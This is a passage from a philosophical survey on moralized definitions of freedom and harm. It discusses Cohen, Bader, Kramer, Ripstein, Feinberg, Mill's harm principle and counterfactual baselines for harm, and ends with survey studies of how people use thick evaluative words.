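4. Then the effort William puts into his longer walk is involuntary.
5. Making someone act involuntarily violates that person's rights.
6. So Giles has a duty not to make William take another route, and therefore a duty not to build the fence.
7. But by step 1, he has no such duty.

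Dominiak concludes that we should reject step 3. No contradiction arises for Fred, who really did have a duty not to build his fence.

The weak point is step 5, which Dominiak says holds "under libertarianism". Cohen was not a libertarian, and he meant his example to show that people can force others to do things without violating their rights. Anyone who accepts step 5 has already rejected that claim. So the argument shows that libertarians can't accept Cohen's description of William, but not that Cohen contradicts himself.

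Clarifying the word "involuntary" doesn't help either. If it means that William had no acceptable alternative, step 4 is plausible but step 5 is false, because a policewoman who makes a burglar put down a stolen television doesn't violate his rights. If it means that somebody violated William's rights, step 5 is trivially true, but step 4 no longer follows from step 3, since "forces" in Cohen's sense implies nothing about rights.

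Dominiak's second version of the argument does not assume that all rights are property rights. Suppose an owner puts a gate in his fence and charges people to walk through. If he were forcing them to pay, Dominiak reasons, the payments would be invalid and he would have a duty not to charge. But owners have a right to earn income from their property, so he is not forcing them. This version relies on the premise that forced payments are invalid, which many people accept about muggings and contracts. Cohen could still reject it as a general rule, because a court can force a careless driver to pay damages and the victim is entitled to keep them.

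Near the end, Dominiak concludes more modestly that *if* forcing is understood as whatever prevents a valid transfer of rights, it matters whether the person doing it acted legitimately. This is true and close to Wertheimer's view. But Cohen did not have to understand forcing that way, and Dominiak allows that the libertarian account might still be circular.

### What moralized freedom is good for

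In *Liberty and justice*, Bader defends moralized freedom without denying Cohen's charge. Bader's example of a circular argument is Nozick's most famous one. Suppose everyone starts with an equal share of money, and a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play, making him much richer than anyone else. To keep the shares equal, the state would have to stop the fans from paying him or keep taking the money back. Nozick concluded that liberty conflicts with any theory that requires holdings to fit a pattern, such as equality. He thought his own theory avoided the conflict because it counts any distribution as just if it arose from just acquisitions and voluntary transfers.

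But the police who protect Chamberlain's new house also interfere with people. Nozick can deny that they restrict anyone's freedom only by saying that other people had no right to use the house. Egalitarians can likewise say that the fans had no right to make payments that upset equality, so stopping them would not have restricted their freedom. As Bader points out, any theory of justice becomes compatible with liberty if its supporters may define liberty by the rights the theory grants. The Chamberlain argument therefore works only for people who already accept Nozick's view of who is entitled to what.

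Bader concludes that moralized freedom can't play a fundamental role in justifying a theory of justice. It can still be used to classify actions, which Bader sorts into three groups.

| | Does the person have a duty not to do it? | Does something that violates the person's rights prevent it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | no | no | walking where someone has rightfully put an obstacle |
| Unfree | no | yes | leaving a room after someone has wrongly locked the door |
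| Not-free | yes | either | stealing |

In Bader's scheme, people can be free to do things that they are unable to do. If a stranger is already sitting on the only bench in a park, a walker is free to sit there but can't. People can also lose a freedom without losing an ability. A man who cannot walk is free to walk on his own land, but becomes unfree to do so if a neighbour wrongly builds something that blocks the way.

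This division makes the case of the prisoner less absurd. Zwolinski says that supporters of moralized freedom must call the justly imprisoned robber free, but Bader can say that the robber is not-free to leave, assuming he has a duty to serve his sentence. William is likewise not-free to cross the land, while Victor is unfree to cross it. But the division still wrongly implies that the prison walls make no difference to the robber's freedom to lie on a beach in another country. He is not-free to lie there while he is in his cell, and he is still not-free to do so if he escapes to the beach, because he presumably still has a duty to be in prison.

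Bader defends moralized freedom mainly by distinguishing two ways freedom can matter. We might want to promote it by giving people more and better opportunities. Whether people have a right to take an opportunity is irrelevant for this purpose, since even a wrongful act can benefit the person who does it. We might also want to respect freedom by not interfering. We then need to know which opportunities we must not interfere with, because nobody has to respect an opportunity to commit assault. Moralized freedom covers only the opportunities that others must respect.

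This explains why a woman has a complaint against a man who wrongly locks her in her room for an hour while she is reading, even if he doesn't keep her from anything she wanted to do. Her complaint would otherwise be hard to understand. Bader accepts that the man's act is wrong because it violates her rights, so saying that he made her unfree doesn't add a reason to condemn him. It specifies that the violation was of a kind that stops a person from acting, which reading her diary would not do.

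### Freedom without rights

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer define freedom without mentioning rights. On Kramer's definition, people are free to do something if and only if they are able to do it. Like Steiner, Kramer counts them as unfree to do it only if other people prevent them from doing what they could otherwise do. People who are unable for some other reason are neither free nor unfree. For example, a man is unfree to leave his house if his flatmate has locked him in, but merely unable to leave if a snowdrift blocks the front door. The robber in his cell is unfree whether or not he is guilty, and Victor and William are equally unfree to cross the fields.

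Carter also wants to measure how free people are overall. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains, this requires counting the combinations of actions open to people, not just the single actions. Suppose a girl could go to a party on Saturday and a football match on Sunday. That gives her four possible weekends: both, neither, only the party or only the match. Her parents then say that if she goes to the party, they will keep her at home on Sunday. She can still go to either event, but not both, so three of the four weekends remain.

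Probability matters too. If there is an even chance that her parents will carry out the threat, we might count the fourth weekend as half available and say that she has three and a half. Carter's method is more elaborate, but this simple count shows how threats can reduce freedom even though people can defy them. The thief who can still steal on Steiner's definition probably can't both steal and spend the following year at home.

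Wysocki thinks only a descriptive notion like Kramer's lets us compare how free people are under different systems. A libertarian will say a man is free to smoke in his own house, while someone who thinks freedom covers only what helps people flourish will say he isn't. If we define freedom by each system's own values, every system will count as restricting nobody's freedom as long as people obey its rules.

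Wysocki also accuses libertarians of switching between the two notions. When they say that property makes owners free, they mean that other people won't stop owners from using it, but when they say that it doesn't make anyone else unfree, they mean that other people have no right to use it. If they used either notion consistently, one of these claims would be false or trivial.

The drawback of Carter and Kramer's approach is that every effectively enforced law restricts somebody's freedom, including laws against rape. Property also restricts freedom. If a man can't afford a jacket and tries to walk out of the shop with it, someone will probably stop him, so his lack of money makes him less free. Many libertarians dislike this conclusion, which Cohen used against them, but they can use the same definition to say that taxes make people less free.

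Zwolinski accepts this consequence. When the economist David Friedman objected that this gives the freedom of rapists "the same status" as any other freedom, Zwolinski replied in *Conceptual Claims Aren’t Moral Claims* that Friedman was confusing what the word means with what matters morally. Locking up a guilty man and locking up an innocent one both take away freedom, but only the first is justifiable. There is a moral presumption against interfering with people, which other considerations can override, such as when those people are interfering with somebody else. Zwolinski doesn't think we should simply choose the laws that maximize everyone's total freedom.

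Even a weak presumption in favour of letting a rapist do as he likes may seem odd. Zwolinski could answer that some freedoms are worthless, and he does deny that the freedom to mutilate one's daughters is worth protecting. Deciding which freedoms are worthless takes moral judgement, but we can make that judgement after finding out who is free to do what.

Zwolinski also has a positive reason for preferring the non-moralized definition. He supports private property because he thinks it helps people run their own lives, and he wants to be able to find out if he is wrong. He says it would count strongly against property if it forced workers into badly paid jobs where employers controlled their toilet breaks and political speech. Carter rejects rights-based definitions for much the same reason. It is probably the strongest reason in the dispute, and it should appeal to socialists as much as to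 libertarians.

Love (2025), in *The Right to Freedom*, argues that non-moralized definitions face a dilemma. If they only count how many choices people have, they don't fit our idea of freedom. A slave might have more choices than she would if freed, but she is still a slave. Carter concedes that being a slave doesn't necessarily mean having fewer options. Defenders of the counting approach reply that slaves with kind masters still lose many combinations of actions, because they may be able to speak their minds or keep their masters' favour, but not both. Republicans, who define freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power, answer that a slave would be unfree even if her master were certain never to interfere.

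If a definition counts only some obstacles, such as those created by other people, Love thinks it relies on an unstated moral theory of what people are responsible for. Some definitions do this openly, by counting an obstacle only if someone is morally responsible for it. But we can find out whether a flatmate or the snow is keeping a man indoors without judging anyone, even if we have a moral reason for asking. That reason need not include any view about who owns what, so it does not bring back Cohen's circle.

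### Kant's right to freedom

Love's own solution comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people have only one right just by being human, the right to freedom. By freedom he meant independence from being constrained by another person's choice, as far as that is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. In *Force and Freedom* (2009), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein tried to base all of political morality on this right, including property, contracts and the separation of powers. On his account, people are independent if nobody else decides what purposes they pursue with their own means.

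Valentini, in *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom*, thinks that defining the right to freedom as people's right to use "their own means" is viciously circular. "Their own means" can't refer to whatever people happen to have, because the police don't wrong a thief by stopping him from using his loot. It must refer to the means that people have a right to use, so the right to freedom becomes the right to use what one has a right to use. We can't apply this definition without a list of rights, although it was supposed to give us that list.

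Ripstein's examples show how judgments about freedom can depend on assumptions about what people are entitled to. If Sam opens a shop next to John's and takes his customers, Ripstein says that John is still independent because he can still decide how to use what he has. This assumes that John isn't entitled to any protection from competition. Ripstein also says that someone who buys the last quart of milk in a shop leaves other people's freedom intact and only changes the world in which they act. Ava Thomas Wright (2022) replies in *Kantian Freedom as “Purposiveness”* that if this were the only shop within reach that sold fresh food, another customer might be entitled to find milk there. We agree with Ripstein about the milk because we have already assumed that no other customer has this entitlement.

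Valentini adds that Ripstein sometimes uses a different notion of freedom. Ripstein says that rescuers who use force against a kidnapper coerce him, and that coercion limits freedom. But the kidnapper has no right to keep his victim, so by the first definition the rescuers don't limit his freedom. Ripstein would need a non-moralized definition to say that they do. Yet he could not base all rights on that definition, because it would entitle people to whatever they already had. People's purposes also conflict, so they couldn't all have a right to such freedom at once.

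Ripstein (2012), in *Form and Matter in Kantian Political Philosophy*, answered that his account looks circular only to people who misunderstand the Kantian idea of a right. He accepted that Kantian rights are partly indeterminate, but denied that this is a problem. Love develops a fuller reply, on which Kantian freedom is "moral" but not "moralized". A moralized definition starts with non-interference, then uses a separate theory of rights to exclude some kinds of interference. The Kantian starts with a single right, everyone's right to direct their own will and nobody else's. Being free just means that others respect this right, so the definition doesn't depend on a separate list of rights.

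This is convincing for murder, or for drugging people without their consent. These acts destroy or impair someone's ability to make choices, and we can see that without knowing who owns what. It is less convincing for shops and milk. Love agrees that the innate right doesn't settle who may use which objects, and says people have to settle this together through democratic laws, just as they decide which side of the road to drive on. The innate right limits those laws. They can't permit slavery, for example, and many Kantians think they can't leave people without basic resources.

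Within those limits, though, a country could adopt many different systems of property, and each would secure everyone's freedom once it became law. The right to freedom therefore can't determine which of these systems to choose, although this doesn't make the account viciously circular. Ripstein had said that the idea of independence "carries the justificatory burden of the entire argument", but on Love's version much of that burden falls on what voters decide.

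The Kantian account of freedom also has the familiar problem that a just sentence doesn't restrict a prisoner's rightful freedom. Love answers that there are several kinds of freedom and the Kantian account describes only the kind we have a right to, so the prisoner can be unfree in some other sense. This is a reasonable answer, but anyone who accepts it will need a second definition of freedom to talk about prisons.

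Valentini suggests changing the theory instead, so that people have a right to a certain *amount* of freedom. We could then define freedom without deciding how much of it each person should have. That avoids the circle, but it requires a way to measure freedom, and counting the acts that a country prevents may not be enough. Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had far fewer traffic lights. On a simple count, Albania might turn out to be freer. To avoid this result, we would have to judge how much more worship matters to people than driving through a junction. Such a measure would not be value-free, but it could still be non-moralized, because we could make that judgement without first deciding what anyone has a right to do.

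## Harm

To decide whether a flood harmed a farmer, we have to judge whether it made his life worse, but not what anyone had a right to do. A definition of harm can therefore depend on value judgments without being moralized, as can a measure of freedom that ranks the freedom to worship above the freedom to drive. But people also use "harm" in a sense that applies only when someone wrongs another person.

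The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two senses of harm in *Harm to Others* (1984). In the first, something harms people when it sets back their interests, meaning the things they have a stake in, such as their health or savings. In the second, one person harms another by wronging them, which Feinberg explained as violating their rights without justification or excuse.

Setting back someone's interests and wronging them can each happen without the other. A baker who opens a better shop sets back a rival's interests but doesn't wrong him. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes a case that may show the reverse. Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. On several plausible views she wrongs Adam, but he gets home as healthy and as rich as he would have been anyway. If the risk was itself a harm to Adam, which is the question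 Rowe asks, then Beth also set back his interests. A burglar who takes a family's savings clearly does both. Feinberg thought this overlap was what mattered for the criminal law, so for that purpose he counted something as a harm only if it did both.

### Mill's harm principle

Feinberg was trying to make John Stuart Mill's harm principle usable. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use power over competent adults against their will only "to prevent harm to others". How much power this allows depends on which sense of "harm" we choose.

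If harming people means wronging them, nobody can apply Mill's harm principle without a theory of wrongs. Suppose a government wants to ban blasphemy. Liberals expect the principle to forbid this, but a minister who believes that mocking a religion violates its followers' rights can accept the principle and propose the ban in its name. To answer him, liberals have to argue that believers have no such right, and they can't get that argument from the principle. Feinberg's definition is more useful here, because the minister would also have to show that blasphemy sets back believers' interests, and Feinberg did not normally count hurt feelings as a setback.

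If harming people just means setting back their interests, we can apply the harm principle without a theory of wrongs, but it will also cover a new bakery that takes customers from an old one. Holtug (2002) warns that if any negative effect on a person can count as a harm, the principle will protect too little liberty. Mill had seen this problem, and thought that damage to somebody's interests was necessary but not sufficient to justify interference. He pointed out that people who do well in a competitive examination or an overcrowded profession gain from other people's losses, and he thought society should leave them alone unless they used force, fraud or treachery.

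On this reading, the principle neither condemns the bakery nor protects it. The bakery is safe only because Mill also believes that society does better with competition. Since almost everything worth doing leaves somebody worse off in some way, most of our liberty would depend on further beliefs of this kind.

Holtug considers several narrower definitions of harm, including moralized ones, and concludes that none makes the harm principle plausible. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, find that common accounts of harm cover either too much or too little for the principle's purposes. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, would drop much of this intermediate theorizing, along with concepts such as harm, and compare whole theories of morality and justice directly.

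Folland (2022), in *The Harm Principle and the Nature of Harm*, argues that much of the criticism of the harm principle rests on the mistaken assumption that the principle is plausible only if its supporters have a complete and problem-free account of harm. This seems right about the easy cases. On any ordinary definition of harm, a ban on stabbing people prevents harm and a ban on reading atheist books alone at home does not. Folland's point helps less with cases involving blasphemy or bakeries, where people may disagree about what the principle allows because they mean different things by "harm".

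### Bradley's seven requirements

In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley proposed seven requirements for a good definition, which Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, sets out. A definition of harm should:

1. fit the clear cases (extensional adequacy);
2. let different sorts of beings cause harm and suffer it (ontological neutrality);
3. not presuppose that harming is morally wrong (amorality);
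4. explain what all harms have in common (unity);
5. not presuppose any particular theory of well-being (axiological neutrality);
6. make harm something worth caring about when we consider our own good (prudential importance);
7. make harm something that moral restrictions could sensibly be about (normative importance).

Amorality and axiological neutrality are easy to confuse because both require leaving values out. Amorality excludes moral values, so it rules out Feinberg's second sense of "harm" and the overlap, since we can't apply either without deciding whether somebody acted wrongly.

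Axiological neutrality is neutrality about what is good for people, which Carter would call value-neutrality between theories of well-being. It lets hedonists, who think only pleasure is good for people, use the same definition of harm as everyone else.

Rabenberg finds a possible conflict between amorality and normative importance. Bradley wrote that it should make sense for there to be "deontological restrictions" about harm, which normally forbid an act even in some cases where doing it would have better results. Rabenberg accepts this requirement if Bradley meant only that there is some moral reason not to harm people. Rabenberg would probably reject a stronger requirement, and wonders how a definition could satisfy both that and amorality.

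The two requirements don't directly contradict each other. We can define "poison" without mentioning morality and still sensibly forbid people to put it in each other's food. The difficulty is in choosing between definitions. Suppose a philosopher rejects a definition because it counts the old baker's losses as harm, and she thinks no sensible morality would restrict the opening of bakeries. The definition she adopts instead may contain no moral terms, but she chose it for moral reasons. It would be non-moralized but not value-independent, and we probably can't expect more from a concept that matters this much in ethics.

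Rabenberg tries to avoid even this by deciding whether anyone in an imagined case was harmed before considering whether anyone acted immorally. For example, a thief who takes a thousand dollars from a billionaire wrongs her. Rabenberg thinks that the theft also harms her slightly, and that losing the same amount by accident must therefore harm her slightly too.

### Worse off than what?

The most popular definition is the counterfactual comparative account. It compares how well off someone is as a result of an event with how well off they would have been without it:

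H = W₀ − W₁

Here W₁ is the person's well-being given the event, W₀ is what it would have been without the event, and H is the amount of harm. The event harms the person overall if H is greater than zero and benefits them if H is less than zero. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) finds W₀ by looking at the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur, which is roughly how things would have gone with as little else changed as possible.

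Suppose that Ana punches Bob, whose well-being would have been 70 and is now 60. Then H = 70 − 60 = 10, so she harmed him. A painful operation might take 5 units from a patient and later give her 30, so that H = −25. It harmed her in one respect, or pro tanto, but benefited her overall. (An overall harm can still be morally justified. "Overall" here refers only to how things went for one person.)

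The formula mentions no rights or duties, and the numbers can stand for pleasure, satisfied desires or anything else that makes a life go well. It therefore seems to meet both of Bradley's neutrality requirements.

It also handles some cases better than its main rivals. The temporal account holds that something harms people if it leaves them worse off than they were before. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman objects to this with the case of a patient whose disease is getting worse. If the patient's well-being falls from 50 to 40 after his doctor treats him, but would have fallen to 20 without the treatment, the temporal account implies that the treatment harmed him. The formula gives H = 20 − 40 = −20, which means that the treatment benefited him.

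Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, describe the opposite mistake. A mother doesn't want her sick son to recover fully, so she gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is no worse off than he was before, so on the temporal account she hasn't harmed him, even though he would have been much better off without the drug.

Non-comparative accounts hold that people suffer harm if they are in a bad condition, regardless of how they would otherwise have fared. Seana Shiffrin described this condition as one that clashes with a person's will. Rabenberg replies that mice probably have no wills but can certainly suffer harm. A broader version that counts any bad condition has trouble with people who start out well off. Fritzsche and Unruh (2026), in *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics*, give the example of a punch that slightly damages one of Bob's eyes but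 leaves his vision well above average, so that it harms him without putting him in a bad condition.

The counterfactual account faces two serious problems, the first of which is pre-emption. In an example from Alastair Norcross, a violent man chokes a philosopher who has greeted him, permanently damaging the philosopher's windpipe. If the man had not been learning to manage his anger, he would have dismembered the philosopher instead. If the choking leaves the philosopher at 40 and dismemberment would have left him at 5, then H = 5 − 40 = −35, which implies that the choking greatly benefited the philosopher.

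Some defenders reply that the choking was beneficial overall but harmful in one respect. This reply doesn't work for every case. Johansson and Risberg imagine that the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman would not have been better off in any respect if the Joker had acted differently, so the natural extension of the account implies that the Joker didn't harm him even in one respect.

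The second problem is that failing to benefit someone counts as harm. Suppose Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin is at 70 and would have been at 75 with the clubs, so H = 5 and Batman has harmed him. Bradley objected that merely failing to benefit someone isn't harming them. Defenders could accept the result, but then, as de Villiers-Botha (2018) points out in *Harm*, most of us harm most people most of the time, for instance by keeping the money in our pockets.

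Hanna suggests that some failures to benefit people aren't events, so the formula doesn't apply to them. De Villiers-Botha objects that this rewards selfishness. Suppose two men walk past a drowning child. The first considers jumping in and decides not to, while the second never thinks of it. Only the first made a decision that could count as a harmful event, so only he could be said to have done harm, even though the second cares less about other people.

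### Repairing the baseline

Both problems seem to come from comparing what happened with the wrong alternative. One repair is to compare it with what the agent owed the other person. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use this idea in *Counterfactual harm*, in their solution to a version of the golf clubs case. They observe that the intuition that Alice doesn't harm Bob relies on her having no ethical obligation to give him the clubs, so they treat keeping them as the default. If she had owed Bob the clubs, the same reasoning would presumably make giving them the default, and keeping them would be a harm.

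Immerman discusses a general version of this repair, on which people harm someone if they leave that person worse off than they would have by doing the moral minimum, which is to meet their obligations and do nothing more. This gives the right answer about the choking, since the man was obliged to leave the philosopher alone. It also explains why an owner who neglects his dog harms it, even if he would otherwise have beaten it.

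But this repair makes the definition moralized, which creates a circle if we also want to explain our obligations in terms of harm. Suppose a driver wants to know whether he harmed a cyclist by splashing her. He first has to find out what he owed her. If he owed it to her not to harm her, he has to ask again whether splashing her was a harm. Immerman doesn't think this always defeats the definition, because people can want a definition of harm for purposes other than explaining obligations.

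Immerman's more serious objection is that we are sometimes obliged to do harm. If a dog is about to attack a toddler, and a parent can stop it only by throwing a rock that injures its shoulder, the parent is obliged to throw the rock. Throwing it is then the moral minimum, so the definition implies that the rock doesn't harm the dog, which is very hard to believe. The definition also goes wrong if a man promises to do something nice for his in-laws and does slightly less than he promised, because he breaks an obligation but still helps them.

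Immerman proposes a different baseline, which is how the other person would have fared if the agent had done nothing to them. A police officer who says "I didn't do anything to him" is denying that he harmed anyone, whereas one who says he was just doing what he was supposed to do sounds as if he is excusing a harm.

The table compares four baselines, using made-up numbers. The "Actual" column shows how the person or animal really fares. Each other column gives a baseline and the resulting verdict. The table assumes that the doctor was obliged to treat the patient.

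| | Actual | How things were before | Without the act | Moral minimum | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor slows a patient's decline | 40 | 50: harm | 20: benefit | 40: neither | 20: benefit |
| A man chokes a philosopher | 40 | 80: harm | 5: benefit | 80: harm | 80: harm |
| Batman keeps the golf clubs | 70 | 70: neither | 75: harm | 70: neither | 70: neither |
| A parent injures an attacking dog | 50 | 60: harm | 60: harm | 50: neither | 60: harm |
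| An owner neglects a dog he would otherwise beat | 30 | 60: harm | 10: benefit | 60: harm | 30: neither |

The last column seems right about everything except perhaps the neglected dog. Immerman suggests that neglect may be very wrong without being a harm, and gives the example of an uncle who is supposed to watch his niece at the beach but ignores her, so that she drowns. This is terrible, but drowning her himself would have been worse, and calling only the second a harm helps to explain why. Many people will still think that the uncle harmed his niece.

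Immerman's baseline is non-moralized as long as we can recognize doing nothing without moral judgement. Often we can, but suppose that a landlord who has always paid for his tenants' heating stops paying in January. Has he done something to them, or merely stopped doing something for them? The answer may depend on whether he owed them the heating, in which case the baseline depends on obligations again. The definition also risks ordinary circularity. Everyone in a room slightly reduces the oxygen available to the others, so nobody there literally does nothing to the others. Immerman therefore considers reading "doing nothing" as either "doing virtually nothing" or "neither harming nor benefiting". The first reading is better because the second puts harm back into the definition of harm.

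Hanna repairs the formula in another way. If a free act leaves someone worse off, we should compare it with the closest possible world in which the agent doesn't freely perform an act *of that type*. The man would have been acting on the same intention whether he choked the philosopher or dismembered him, so Hanna treats the two as acts of one type. The choking then counts as a harm, because the right comparison is with a world in which he did neither.

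De Villiers-Botha accuses Hanna of moralizing the concept, because whether an act was free affects whether we should blame someone, not whether anybody was harmed. This seems too quick, since we can find out whether the man could have controlled himself, and what he intended, without judging that he did wrong. Hanna's definition therefore isn't moralized in the sense used here, even if ideas about blame inspired it. De Villiers-Botha has a better objection. Suppose that the philosopher trips over a book and damages his windpipe, but would otherwise have walked into the path of a runaway lawnmower. No free act caused the injury, so Hanna's repair doesn't apply. Hanna has to say that the fall did the philosopher no overall harm, even though the injury is the same.

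A definition of harm could also let people choose the baseline. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than a default level of well-being, which the definition doesn't fix. Suppose an automated system for reading brain scans misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. His family compare this with what a human doctor would have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy overall, and that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes this policy could have produced. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition can represent this as a disagreement about the default.

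Leaving the default open is an advantage if we want to describe the dispute. As with MacCallum's formula for freedom, both sides can fill in the definition as they like, so we can't use it alone to decide whether the hospital harmed the patient. The definition contains no moral judgement, but the family make one in applying it if they choose their default because they think the hospital owed him a human doctor.

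Norcross thinks the context of a conversation fixes the comparison, so the choking may count as a harm in one conversation but not another. *Some acts really harm* defends the standard account against this view. Johansson and Risberg object that a rule against harming people would then be hard to follow, since a man can't both choke someone relative to one conversation and refrain relative to another.

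Their own, much simpler proposal is that an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects that person's well-being. This gives the right result in the tear gas case, because an event can adversely affect something even if something equally bad would otherwise have happened, as when a stock market crash hurts an economy. They deny that the definition is circular, because an ill-advised revision can adversely affect a poem even though nobody can harm a poem, so "adversely affect" doesn't just mean "harm".

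This reply is convincing, and the definition may well be true, but it gives little help to people who disagree. Whether Batman adversely affected Robin's well-being by keeping the golf clubs is as unclear as whether he harmed him. Johansson and Risberg think this counts in their favour, because a good definition of an unclear concept should leave the unclear cases unclear. Thieme's more ambitious proposal, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, revises the counterfactual account to prioritize the alternatives relevant to the "prudential question" that a situation raises. If we can identify this question by thinking only about the person's own good, this would be another repair that doesn't rely on morality.

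### Bad for someone, or wrong

All these definitions rely on some idea of how well a person's life is going. De Villiers-Botha argues that this makes the counterfactual account's neutrality about well-being "illusory". On this view, when we decide whether someone suffered harm, we consider how well off the person already is as well as comparing two possible outcomes. It seems wrong to say that Batman harmed Robin by keeping the golf clubs, because we assume that Robin is doing fine without them. Now suppose that Robin is clinically depressed, that his psychiatrist has told him to take up golf, and that he can't afford any clubs. De Villiers-Botha thinks it is then more plausible that Batman harms him by keeping them, especially if Batman doesn't much need them.

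That last detail weakens the argument. How much Batman needs the clubs affects whether he ought to hand them over, but not how badly off Robin is without them. So if it changes our verdict, we are probably judging what Batman owes Robin and calling the result a harm, which is the mistake de Villiers-Botha finds in Hanna.

De Villiers-Botha is right, however, that nobody can use the formula without some view about well-being. Suppose a drug makes a scholar permanently cheerful and unable to concentrate. A hedonist may conclude that it benefited him, while someone who thinks people do well by getting what they want may conclude that it harmed him. Both can accept H = W₀ − W₁ because it doesn't specify the numbers for W₀ and W₁. The definition is therefore neutral between their views, but it isn't value-free, because each of them must rely on a view about well-being to apply it.

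This matters less than it might seem, because the objection that asking about harm is trivial or circular depends on a judgement that an act is wrong, while the formula requires only a judgement that something is bad for someone. If harming people means leaving them worse off than they would have been, we can sensibly ask whether harming them is ever justified. For example, the rock was bad for the dog, but the parent was right to throw it. We can also argue without circularity that an act was wrong because it harmed someone, since we can establish that it was bad for the victim before we decide whether it was wrong.

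A smaller version of the objection does apply. On this definition, the question "Is an overall harm ever good for the person who suffers it?" is trivial, and "it was bad for her because it harmed her" is not an argument. This matters when people disagree about what is good for someone. For example, relatives may disagree about whether a doctor should help a dying woman end her life because they disagree about whether more weeks of life would be good for her. They can't settle that by asking whether her death would harm her.

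Theories of well-being can also reintroduce moral judgements. Immerman suggests that if someone violates your trust, the violation may leave you worse off even apart from its effects. If being wronged is bad for people in itself, we sometimes have to decide whether somebody wronged them before we can tell how well off they are. Similarly, anyone who thinks that virtue is part of a good life has to judge whether a man behaved well before judging how well his life went. The formula would still contain no moral terms, but people who held these theories couldn't always apply it without making moral judgements, whereas a hedonist could.

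In *Harm*, Folland (2025) analyses harm in terms of attitudes instead. Roughly, an event harms me if and only if it is fitting for me to disfavour it *for my own sake*. This resembles Wiggins's account of value, and "fitting" is an evaluative word. But the phrase "for my own sake" separates what is bad for me from what is wrong. A man who reads about a massacre in another country should disfavour it, but for the victims' sake, so he can condemn it without believing that it harmed him.

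### Doing without harm

Bradley thought that no definition met his requirements. He called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted it to "go the way of phlogiston", a substance that chemists once believed was released when things burned. He didn't deny that we have reasons not to hurt each other, but thought that moral philosophers should state these reasons in other terms. His main evidence was that every existing account faces serious counterexamples. He also thought that our judgements about harm are "muddied by moralizing", because believing that an act is wrong makes people more likely to call it harmful.

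Johansson and Risberg answer that a series of failed definitions doesn't show that a concept is a jumble. Some of the definitions failed because they counted too many things as harms, as the counterfactual account does with the golf clubs, and treating harm as a mixture of several things wouldn't rule out any of these extra harms. They think moralizing should encourage people who want a definition. If some of our judgements about harm really come from our opinions about right and wrong, a philosopher may be entitled to ignore those judgements when they conflict with her theory. This is a fair point, but she would need an independent way to tell which judgements to ignore, or she could dismiss any counterexample she liked.

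*Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025), one of the papers in Folland's thesis, considers several arguments for giving up the concept of harm, including the claims that the concept is defective and that harm is morally insignificant. Folland finds none of these arguments convincing. A lack of satisfactory definitions is not enough to show that the concept is defective, since "painful" and "red" are also hard to define and nobody proposes to abandon them.

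Bradley's suggestion looks better where people use the word "harm" in different ways without noticing. Fritzsche and Unruh describe a man who can no longer make decisions after a severe stroke. Aggressive treatment will probably keep him alive, but with permanent physical and mental impairments. They imagine that his neurologist thinks continuing treatment doesn't harm him, because he would otherwise die. His partner thinks it may harm him, because he is so much worse off than before the stroke. The clinical ethicist thinks his condition could be a harm whatever the alternatives are.

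Fritzsche and Unruh want people in this situation to explain what they mean by "harm". They could then stop using the word, and their mistakes might be easier to see. The partner compares the man's present life with his life before the stroke, but the stroke caused that difference, not the treatment. The neurologist compares survival with death and assumes without argument that survival is better for the man.

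But moral philosophers who gave up the word "harm" would still face the problem that made it hard to define. Suppose they replaced the rule against harming people with a rule against leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The new rule would not forbid choking the philosopher, because the man who choked him would otherwise have dismembered him. To forbid the choking, they would have to choose another baseline to compare it with, such as leaving the philosopher alone or giving him what he was owed.

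## How ordinary speakers use these words

Philosophers usually defend their definitions by appealing to what people would say, for example that the man who choked the philosopher harmed him, but they seldom check whether people would say it. Since the early 2000s, psychologists and some philosophers have tested such claims by surveying hundreds of people at a time. Their results bear on whether the moral judgement in a loaded word is part of its meaning or only of how people use it, and on whether people let their moral opinions decide when a word applies.

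### Taking the judgement back

If "cruel" only hints that an act was bad, a speaker should be able to call an act cruel and then deny she is saying it was bad, without contradicting herself. Willemsen and Reuter (2020), in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, tested this with 205 people. Each read sentences in which a speaker denies part of what her words would normally convey, and rated from 1 to 9 how far she contradicts herself. The average was 7.17 for sentences that seem contradictory, as when she calls something a couch but denies she is saying that it is furniture. It was 3.74 when she took back only a hint, as when she remarks that it is dark but denies she is saying that anyone should turn on the lights. When she took back the evaluation in a thick word, the average was 6.49, much closer to the score for contradictory sentences.

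A year later, Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, repeated the test with 779 people and twelve thick words.

| What the speaker takes back | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Part of the literal meaning (a couch is furniture) | 7.33 |
| The judgement in a negative word, applied to behaviour | 7.29 |
| The judgement in a negative word, applied to character | 7.21 |
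| The judgement in a positive word, applied to character | 6.22 |
| The judgement in a positive word, applied to behaviour | 5.98 |
| A hint that nearly always goes with the words ("some of the cookies" suggests not all) | 3.04 |
| A hint that depends on the situation | 2.70 |

Ratings for negative words did not differ significantly from those for literal meaning. "Cruel", applied to behaviour, scored 8.05, almost the same as the couch, while "honest" scored only 5.12.

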